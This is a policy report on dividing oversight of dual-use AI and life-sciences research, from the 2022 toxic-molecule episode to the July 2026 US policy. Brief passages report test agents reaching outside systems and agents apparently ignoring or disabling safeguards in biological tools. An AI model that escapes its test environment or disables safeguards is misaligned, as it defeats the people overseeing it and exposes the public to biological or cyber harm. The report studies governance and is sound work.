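# Dividing oversight of dual-use AI research among universities, companies and governments

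## Dual-use AI research and the points where it can be reviewed

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but its results or products could also be used to cause serious harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), examples include models that design proteins and tests of how well AI systems can break into computers. Universities, companies and governments each control part of this work, but it remains unsettled which of them should review it before researchers carry it out, use it or publish it.

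In 2022, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in Raleigh, North Carolina, reported that it had redirected a model built for finding medicines to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made or tested any of them, so, as the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the episode showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model but not how toxic the new molecules were.

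No university, company committee or government body appears to have had a duty to review the work beforehand. The company did the work for a talk at a conference of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, later wrote in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez reviewed and approved the resulting paper before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers cut details even after the authors had censored themselves. Both checks came after the model had produced its list, and Spiez had invited the talk.

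The US National Institutes of Health had funded the company's machine-learning software, and Filippa Lentzos, an academic at King's College London, co-authored the paper. King's presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug researchers in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). United States policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) then dealt with laboratory work on pathogens and toxins, but this was in silico research, meaning research done only on computers. The team wrote that they had been vaguely aware of security worries about such work but had assumed that these did not apply to them. Ekins has since called for oversight of in silico research and for an assessment of benefits and risks before a project starts. He has also asked whether the paper should have been published at all.

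### Two kinds of research

"Dual use" has an older meaning in export law, where it describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Researchers tend to mean something closer to the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, as defined in *Thorny Roses*, a study of language technology by Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023). This definition assumes good intentions, which settle little about responsibility. The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn’t Enough* that focusing on researchers' intentions misses how harm arises later, as research circulates and other people repurpose it.

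A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design. Many of these models have a narrow purpose that their developers know from the start. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, give the example of EVEScape, a model built to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. A reviewer could have judged the risk of that project from its description. Broader biological models, which their developers can adapt to many tasks, are harder to judge in advance.

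The other kind of work concerns general-purpose models, which frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable ones) test for hacking, acting without supervision and misbehaviour such as evading controls. These models often develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. In August 2026 OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. No proposal written before training could have settled whether the model would meet it. The tests also carry risks. In the July 2026 incidents, test agents at three laboratories reached outside systems.

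The two kinds of work are also starting to merge. An AI agent, meaning a general-purpose model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, can choose and operate a biological model for a user who lacks the training. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the frontier developers' industry body, warns that the combination may have capabilities that neither part shows when evaluated alone. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside individual biological tools. A university that carefully reviews its own protein model and a company that carefully reviews its own agent could therefore both miss dangers that arise when the two are used together.

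### Where review can take place

Research can first be reviewed when it is proposed for funding. The funder controls this review, and may be a government agency, a charity or, where a company pays for its own research, the managers who set the budget. Hanke and colleagues favour review at this stage because some precautions are possible only before training. For instance, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left some viral sequences out of its training data, which made it worse at tasks open to misuse while preserving its general performance. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, also wants measures early in the research process, arguing that AI is difficult to govern. Early review works best for projects with a stated purpose. A funder can learn much less from it about what a general-purpose model may turn out to do.

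Once the work is under way, control passes to the people running the experiment and their institution, who choose the data, decide which tools an agent may use and can halt a run. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It said it was still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) suggest that funders and institutions could require evaluations before use, limits on capabilities and audit logs for any scientific agent with access to biological design, chemistry or hacking tools. They also propose that cloud laboratories, which run experiments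 for remote customers, require logged human authorisation for any physical experiment that an AI system initiates. The laboratory's operator would then have a veto that the researcher and the funder do not.

A company can then use a model internally, before or without releasing it to the public. The developer alone controls this stage, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage between research and external release, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release.

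At publication, authors decide what to submit, and outside editors and peer reviewers decide what a journal prints. Editors and reviewers have limited reach, since many biological AI models appear without peer review and a company can keep its results to itself. In a 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, language-technology researchers also reported considering misuse mostly when forming ideas and writing papers, and less after submission, although harms are often easier to identify once a model or dataset exists. Only 48 of 256 participants completed the survey, so it is a weak guide to the field as a whole.

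The last decision, and the hardest to reverse, is whether to release a model's weights, the numerical values it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. The developer makes this decision and can make it only once. Hanke and colleagues note that after an open release nobody can add safeguards to existing copies or monitor how people use them, and that users can restore removed abilities by further training. A company that keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers can still change the terms or withdraw the service. It can also decline to release a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such a decision keeps the model from the public but does not determine whether the company uses it internally.

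### Who does the research

Companies build nearly all the leading general-purpose models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counted 95 notable models released in 2025, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Industry produced 87 (91.6%), collaborations between industry and academia produced five, other organisations produced two, and universities working on their own produced one. OpenAI alone accounted for 19.

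These figures cover only prominent models. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* lists Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, which include having over a million monthly users or costing over a million dollars to train. Both criteria favour companies. Data for 2026 were still incomplete in late November. Even so, a gap of 87 to one is too wide for the criteria alone to explain, so a rule binding only universities would miss most frontier work. Outsiders also have little to examine, because developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code.

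Biology looks quite different. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities produced the vast majority of those with public documentation, but companies are far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable. The database identifies the developers' institutions for only about 72% of models and has little information on what pharmaceutical companies build in-house.

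Precautions differ as sharply as ownership, and are much more common in the sector with the most capable models than in the one with more open tools. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of the frontier language models in its database and for 1.4% of the other models, but did not assess whether the safeguards work. About 23% of all the models had open weights, and only 3.8% were available solely through a controlled interface. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of a report by the research organisation RAND, said that drug and biotechnology companies already restrict access to much of what they own, and that open-source tools and data, including those from academia, are the greater concern.

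This division of labour may not last. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that Anthropic bought the drug-discovery start-up Coefficient Bio and that OpenAI formed partnerships with two biotechnology companies. NTI expects that such moves could shift innovation in biology from academia towards industry. Oversight built around university laboratories would then miss biological work as well.

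### Five questions to ask of a reviewer

A committee, an agency and a company's safety team differ in many ways, and five questions help to compare them.

1. **Does it see the work in time?** A funder sees a plan and a journal sees a finished result. Neither necessarily sees what happens in between.
2. **Does it know enough?** Reviewing a biological AI model takes knowledge of AI, biosecurity and national security together. Hanke and colleagues call that combination very scarce, and some of the relevant intelligence is classified.
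3. **Is it independent of those who gain?** *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025), an article in the journal *Research Ethics*, argues that biases and limited knowledge lead scientists to misjudge the risks and benefits of their own work. Its remedy is to share the responsibility with others who can analyse them more impartially.
4. **Can it stop the work?** In the 2022 case the journal could remove details from the paper, but by then the model had finished its run.
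5. **To whom does it answer?** A researcher needs some way to challenge a wrongful refusal, and the public needs some way to challenge a careless approval. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes how hard it already is to appeal the decisions of many institutional review boards, the committees that protect the people studied in research.

### The case for and against each reviewer

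Universities have the best claim to review academic biology because they employ the researchers and already run review committees. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should instead become evaluators and ethical stewards of knowledge. The main objection is that a university gains from its researchers' grants and publications. Hanke and colleagues propose requiring the lead researcher to flag a model for review, but they concede that he or she might stay silent to protect future funding. Expertise is also a problem. Ethics review has traditionally looked at harm to study participants, and only 37.5% of respondents to the survey by Kaffee and colleagues felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse.

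A frontier developer can see records that no outsider can, including an agent's tool calls, the code it runs and the data it opens, and these may contain the warning signs that the agent is dangerous. The developer can also stop a training run immediately, without a hearing or a court order, but it has a commercial interest in continuing. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) makes the common complaint that many companies tested their models for dangerous behaviour in private and did not have to disclose what they found or what they did about it. A company's decision to hold back a model is evidence that internal review can constrain it, but weaker evidence about review in the cases where the company went ahead.

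Governments have no product to sell and can set one rule for both universities and companies. A common rule matters because funding conditions, the usual instrument in research, bind only institutions that accept public money. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues that the same biosecurity policies should apply to the significant amount of biological modelling done outside government-supported institutions. The chief objection is that governments may lack the competence and speed to oversee this work. Funding agencies may lack reviewers who understand the models, and security agencies have few channels for passing on what they know. Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent mandatory review could push development towards countries or institutions with poor oversight. Ekins wants more oversight but raises the possibility that restrictions on AI could become part of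 a broader attack on science.

The remaining option is to divide the work. The Frontier Model Forum says that no single entity can manage the risks of agents combined with biological tools, and that developers are in no position to monitor all such tools. An industry body has an obvious interest in shared responsibility, but the point about monitoring seems right. However, Hanke and colleagues caution that if institutional review boards start reviewing biological AI models without more staff and expertise, the quality of both the new reviews and the existing ones could suffer.

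## United States life-sciences review from 2004 to 2025

People who want AI research reviewed before it starts often cite the life sciences. Over two decades, the United States built a system there that divided review among researchers, committees at their institutions and the federal agencies that funded the research. The system grew piecemeal, usually after a controversy, and in May 2025 the White House ordered an overhaul.

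### The Fink report

The basic design comes from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Academies report by a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee concluded that existing rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms but did not address the misuse of knowledge. No national or international body had the authority to weigh an experiment's risks against its benefits before it took place.

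The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change the range of species it infects, help it escape detection, or help turn it into a weapon. The list covered only microbes and their products, and the committee expected it to need widening.

The Fink committee wanted existing bodies to carry out the review. Any institution that took money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for recombinant DNA work had to have an institutional biosafety committee, and about 400 of these had registered. Researchers would mark on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The biosafety committee would clear most projects and refer the difficult ones to a national NIH panel, and possibly to the NIH director, who could refuse permission.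 The Fink committee wanted this review early because scientists often share results in talks and conversations long before they submit a paper.

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It argued that vague controls on "sensitive but unclassified" findings would do more harm to research on biological defence than the occasional dangerous paper would. It also proposed an advisory board of scientists and security experts, which the government set up as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board could advise on policy and on individual papers, but it could not approve or stop anything.

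### The H5N1 dispute

The board received its hardest case at the publication stage. In October 2011 two NIH-funded groups submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin to *Nature*. Both papers reported genetic changes that allowed the virus to pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's paper described mutations in haemagglutinin, the protein the virus uses to attach to cells. No federal policy had required a review of either project for possible misuse before it began.

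In December the NSABB advised the journals to leave out some details. Fouchier's team disagreed but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, and the editor of *Nature* called the recommendation unprecedented.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). By then it had received clearer manuscripts, advice from influenza specialists, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). The board now judged that the findings applied directly to current and future work on influenza.

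The board's vote was advisory. Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, agreed with the board's advice and told the journals so. Collins announced their agreement on 20 April, as reported in The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. The journals still had to decide whether to print the papers.

The reversal shows how much such judgements depend on what reviewers happen to know at the time. Both the papers and the evidence had changed since December, so the earlier advice was not necessarily careless. A third of those voting still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper. Whatever the reviewers advised, the experiments were already over and both groups knew how to repeat them.

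Caution also had drawbacks. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall linked gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows to the difficulty of studying it.

### The 2012 and 2014 policies

The United States Government (2012) issued its first DURC policy on 29 March, the day the board began its second H5N1 meeting. It applied to 15 agents and toxins, among them the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu and botulinum toxin. Hebbeler, a White House science official, later presented the policy as three questions:

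1. Does the research involve one of the 15 agents or toxins?
2. Does it aim to produce one of seven effects? These resembled the Fink committee's list, with some changes. Recreating an extinct agent, for instance, became a category of its own.
3. Does it meet the definition of DURC, meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat?

The 2012 policy required funding agencies to check proposals and progress reports for dual use research of concern, assess its risks and benefits, and agree with the researcher or institution on a plan to reduce the risks. A plan could change the experiment, add security measures or settle how and when to publish. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily, classify the research or withdraw the funding. If an agency could not change the terms of a grant already running, it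 could only ask for cooperation.

The United States Government (2014) then added duties for institutions, with effect from September 2015. The reasoning was that institutions know their own research best. The policy kept the same agents and effects, because this kind of oversight would be new to many institutions. The process ran as follows:

1. The lead researcher notified the institutional review entity (IRE) of any work with a listed agent, and gave an opinion on whether it would produce a listed effect.
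2. The IRE, a committee of at least five people, checked that opinion and decided whether the project was DURC.
3. Within 30 days of the review, the institution told the funding agency about every project that combined a listed agent with a listed effect, including those the committee had decided were not DURC.
4. For DURC, the institution sent the agency a draft risk plan within 90 days. The agency was to respond within 30 days and settle the plan within 60. Work was not to go ahead without an approved plan.
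5. The committee reviewed each plan at least once a year, and the researcher had to report new concerns as they arose.

An institution could assign the review of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to its existing biosafety committee or to an outside body, including a commercial one. It had to let researchers appeal DURC decisions internally. If it broke the rules, it could lose the grant in question and its other federal life-sciences funding.

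US policy kept the local tier of review from the Fink committee's design but replaced the national panel with the agency that funded the work.

### The 2017 framework

In autumn 2014 the government also paused funding for certain experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause led to a separate framework in 2017, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied to the research it funded.

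The framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that a potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased either property, so the framework did not cover viruses found in nature.

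When an agency such as NIH received a proposal that it reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a department-level group before funding it. The group weighed the risks and benefits and made a non-binding recommendation. Universities had no well-defined part in the process, although they ran the laboratories.

### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

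In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a single policy to replace the two DURC policies and the 2017 framework. It sorted research into two categories. The first covered DURC and expanded it from 15 agents to all those on the federal select-agent list and most of the pathogens in NIH's two highest risk groups. It also increased the number of effects covered from seven to nine. The second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, including some that would cause only moderate disease. Researchers and institutions had to identify work in both categories, and a federal department also reviewed work in the second. The policy also encouraged voluntary attention to in silico research.

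The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for the policy to be revised or replaced. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the policy as rescinded. The order also called for a pause in federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and NIH suspended funding for such projects in June 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The replacement came in July 2026. The widest version of the shared system therefore never had a period of normal operation to learn from.

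### How well the system worked

The department-level group reviewed only three proposals between 2017 and January 2023, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Few researchers may have proposed such work, or funders may have referred too little of it. GAO could not rule out the second explanation. HHS had set no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so two officials could read the same proposal differently, and the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

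Figures for dual-use research of concern (DURC) are harder to find. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2026 that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reports the number of projects involving certain higher-risk pathogens to other parts of the government but not to the public. In 2023, GAO had asked HHS to define its terms and to say more about who conducts its reviews and how those reviewers apply the criteria, but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

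The NSABB carried out the broadest evaluation of the system. Two working groups heard from researchers, university administrators, agency staff, publishers and security experts. In its draft findings of January 2023, the NSABB (2023) concluded that the DURC policies appeared to have worked as intended, but only for "a small fraction" of life-sciences research. A fixed list of agents adapts slowly, and some institutions had already chosen to review all their pathogen research. The board proposed covering research on any pathogen or toxin if the work could be expected to produce one of the seven effects. It found the 2017 definitions too narrow and wanted to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. It advised against reviewing in silico research for the time being, less than a year after Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published its toxic-molecule search.

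Virologists resisted the proposals. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that 150 of them had warned against cumbersome rules that would hold back preparation for pandemics. The board relied mainly on testimony and existing documents, and does not appear to have checked a sample of committee decisions to see whether they were right.

Evidence about the committees themselves is thin. When the government consulted on the 2014 policy, it received 38 responses from 27 organisations and individuals. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records 19 comments on using biosafety committees for dual-use review. In twelve of these, respondents said this would be less burdensome than creating a new body, while in four they objected or asked for more information. In other comments, respondents questioned whether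 committees could recognise the risks and whether different institutions would reach the same conclusions. These comments are predictions that self-selected respondents made a year or more before the policy took effect.

In the most detailed later study, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in Reno, Nevada, for two days in October 2024. They recorded two plenary and 16 small-group discussions of the forthcoming policy and coded more than 200,000 words of transcript. Participants supported the policy's aims but could not tell what it covered. They asked what "directly" and "reasonably" meant, what a risk plan should contain, and who would carry out the inspections. One feared having to review routine work on every *E. coli* strain on campus. Another had asked the White House for promised guidance on a related policy about synthetic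 DNA, but learned that there would be none and that officials wanted to hear what the institution ended up doing.

The study's participants were invited, and they discussed a policy that nobody had yet applied. The study is good evidence that committees would have interpreted the rules differently, but it cannot show how often they let dangerous work through. No published study appears to have measured that.

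### Three criticisms and the replies

The system relied on researchers to notice and report their own risky work. Some may not recognise the risk, and the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals team admitted that it had not. Others may not want the delay. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug and others finding that high-status senior investigators often resist safety requirements. *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), the Institute for Progress think tank's response to a government consultation, argued that institutions should identify such research themselves, subject to spot audits. It also said, without giving figures, that laboratories often do not follow the methods they propose for identifying risky work.

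The government had considered this problem in 2014. Its first draft asked researchers only to report the use of a listed agent and left the committee to assess the effects of the research. Of the 14 comments on whether researchers should also assess these effects, nine were in favour and four against. Two institutions with experience of dual-use review reported that involving the researcher improved both the review and compliance. The final policy asked for the researcher's opinion but left the decision with the committee.

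All 15 agents also fell under the select-agent regulations, which require laboratories to register them, so an institution could in principle check its researchers' reports independently against its own records. This check depends on a list of agents, but if a policy covers any pathogen that might acquire a dangerous property, as the NSABB recommended, institutions cannot use a register to find projects that researchers have failed to report. Widening the scope therefore makes the system rely more on researchers to identify their own projects, and the same would be true of a rule for AI research based on what a model might become able to do.

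Another weakness of the 2014 process was that an institution did not have to tell the government about a project if its committee accepted that the project would have none of the seven effects. After that, only the researcher continued to watch for a change. The funding agency also assessed federally funded projects, but privately funded projects at the same university received no second assessment.

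Another objection is that universities have a stake in their researchers' grants and publications. The policy excluded committee members from reviewing projects in which they took part or had a direct financial interest. This dealt with personal conflicts but not with the interest that every employee shares in the institution's success.

The funding agency had to approve the plan for any DURC, but agencies have a conflict of interest because they want the research they pay for to succeed. NIH had funded both H5N1 groups, and its director then helped to decide the government's position on publishing their results. Under the 2017 framework, an agency could in principle have funded a project against the department's advice. An institution that broke the rules also risked losing far more money than a single grant was worth, but this safeguard works only if someone detects the breach.

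GAO's five elements of effective oversight include independence, meaning that the overseer should be structurally separate from those it oversees. Neither a university committee nor a funding agency fully meets that test. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for a separate body. Gerald Parker, one of its co-authors, chaired the NSABB during its 2023 review. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk life-sciences research. Such a board would remove the financial conflict of interest but would know less about each laboratory than the people who work there.

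The last criticism is that much privately funded research lay outside the system. The National Academies said in 2004 that the Fink committee wanted its review to apply in universities, government laboratories and businesses, whatever the source of the money. Under the 2014 policy, an institution that received any federal money for life sciences had to review all its work with the listed agents, including work that a company or charity paid for. A company with no such federal money had no obligations, though the government "strongly encouraged" it to review its own research.

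The NSABB recommended equal treatment in 2016 and again in 2023. At its January 2023 meeting, the bioethicist Nir Eyal pointed out that the government had never acted on the 2016 recommendation (NSABB 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that GAO has been asking since 2009 for a single federal body to assess the risk from unsupervised private research. That request was still open in December 2025. Without such an assessment, it is hard to say how large the gap in oversight is.

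Private laboratories had to follow the select-agent regulations, which have the force of law and apply regardless of who funds the work, and some companies followed NIH's biosafety guidelines voluntarily. The select-agent regulations control who may hold and transfer a pathogen, but they do not require anyone to assess whether the knowledge gained from an experiment could help someone cause harm. The officials who enforced them had no role in the DURC policies. Funding conditions cannot impose such an assessment on laboratories that receive no federal money, and Executive Order 14292 called for a separate strategy for research without federal funding.

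## The July 2026 United States policy and its treatment of computational research

The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, more than a year after Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement policy. The single 12-page document replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. It keeps a review committee at each institution, adds a national panel, and bans federal funding for some experiments that the older policies would have allowed with a risk plan. It places few restrictions on research done only on computers.

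### What the policy bans

Under the policy, research on a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) if it could seriously harm society and it aims at, produces or has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes. The outcomes are making the agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing what it can infect, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct agent. They closely match the seven effects in the 2012 and 2014 policies. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life.

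The larger change is that the policy now covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin capable of causing harm, whereas the 2014 policy covered only 15 agents and toxins. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for a federation of scientific societies, describes this as a move from focusing on a limited list of pathogens to focusing on the potential consequences of the research. UCLA (2026) told its researchers within days that the policy applied to all biological agents. The government's biosecurity advisory board had recommended a similar expansion in 2023, but it proposed reviewing the additional research rather than banning it.

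"Potential DGOF" is a category between banned and ordinary research, and covers work that could produce one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after the national panel has reviewed it to confirm that it is not DGOF. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure or example to distinguish a non-trivial likelihood from the "substantial risk" that triggers the ban. According to a footnote, readers should also weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm. The ban therefore depends partly on a judgement about benefits, and two reviewers could easily classify the same experiment differently.

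The policy also restricts research abroad. Agencies may not fund life-sciences research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. China is among the countries affected, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Other foreign projects that could pose a threat need an assessment of whether the institution can oversee them properly.

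### How a proposal moves through the system

A researcher seeking federal funding for any life-sciences project must first decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF, and attest to the answer in writing. If it may be either, the researcher and the institutional review entity (IRE) carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal.

The IRE must have at least five members with enough life-sciences expertise to review such work, and none may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. The policy encourages institutions to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee. It is less clear about which institutions need an IRE. The section on responsibilities requires one only at institutions that propose or support work that could be DGOF, while the section on deadlines requires one at every institution that receives federal life-sciences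 money.

Each institution also names an Institutional Contact for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research, who certifies that every application for federal funding is accurate and truthful. The institution separately attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher classified it correctly. The two parties who have vouched for the project at this point both work for the institution.

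The funding agency then checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for risky work that the institution missed. If it wants to fund potential DGOF, it asks the researcher and the IRE for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF occurs, and add safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access and advance notice to journals. The agency passes these documents to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB).

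The ITPRB is to make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. To qualify, a project must have benefits that exceed its risks, and it must either respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or be critical to national security. Once the agency has funded a project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan, and the agency must approve any changes to the plan.

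The panel revives an idea from the 2004 Fink report, which proposed a national body to take the difficult cases. It should be more visible than the department-level group that reviewed three proposals in about five years, because it must publish an annual report on its recommendations and name its members. It is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and its recommendation informs the funding agency's decision. The policy does not specify what happens if an agency disagrees with the panel. It also does not give researchers a way to appeal, which the 2014 policy required institutions to provide.

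The policy lists more than a dozen fields from which the ITPRB should draw its members, including microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. AI and computational biology are not on the list, although the panel may add other fields. An IRE's required members need expertise only in the life sciences. A committee could therefore meet every requirement without including anyone who can judge what a biological AI model can do.

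### Audits and penalties

Unlike the 2014 policy, the new system leaves a record of all proposals that institutions judge harmless, because every researcher who applies for federal funding must attest to a classification. The ITPRB may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. These audits are the policy's most direct way of addressing risky work that researchers do not recognise or do not report. However, 25% is a maximum, and the policy allows the panel to audit none. Since every federally funded life-sciences proposal needs an attestation, auditing even a small percentage could be a great deal of work for one panel.

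Researchers must also monitor funded projects for changes. If a project starts to look like potential DGOF, the researcher should halt it, complete a risk-benefit analysis with the IRE and inform the agency. If a project may have become DGOF, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the IRE, the certifying official and the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The government may also treat one person's violation as a violation by the whole institution. Every award must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, a phrase from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. An institution that falsely certifies compliance therefore risks a fraud case as well as the loss of a grant.

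The penalties apply to deliberate lies and to a failure "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research". Penalizing that failure gives researchers a strong reason to look carefully, but combined with a loose definition, it also gives them a reason to report harmless work or avoid a subject.

### What exists in December 2026

The government gave itself until 18 October to create the ITPRB and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions and publish its lists of foreign entities of concern. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their IREs, name certifying officials and arrange annual training. Another passage gives agencies the same 180-day deadline to adapt the rules to their own programmes, so some guidance may not be due until January. In early December it was unclear whether the ITPRB was operating or the guidance was complete.

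These dates matter because funding stays suspended until both are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, keeps all work identified as potential DGOF on hold until the agency has its own requirements. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the work as paused. The suspension dates from 2025, when NIH also ended support for such projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. 虎嗅网 reports that about 40 projects remained paused under the new policy, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. The government has therefore formally replaced the old system, but nobody can yet judge the new one by its decisions.

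NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules, which protect laboratory workers and the public from accidents. The existing rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever funds it. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), institutions would give a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years and subject to NIH approval, instead of registering their biosafety committees and updating the details each year.

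The draft would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Comments closed on 19 October. Because the draft covers work "in laboratory settings" with biohazards, it would not require a biosafety committee to review a project carried out entirely on computers. NIH also asked how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, so under the draft a company without NIH funding could choose whether to comply.

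### Reactions to the policy

ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, argues in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy turns several complex and subjective policies into one clear standard, with a public-facing panel to assess dangerous work impartially. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition on DGOF and linked it to the strong and transparent oversight he had promised at his confirmation hearing.

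Few of the scientists who have commented are persuaded that the policy is clear. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of this research, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict depending on how officials apply it, as 虎嗅网 recounts. The undefined thresholds and the footnote on benefits support his view. Biosafety staff raised similar complaints about the 2024 policy before it was due to start, and the new document replaces the wording they objected to with terms that are just as open to interpretation.

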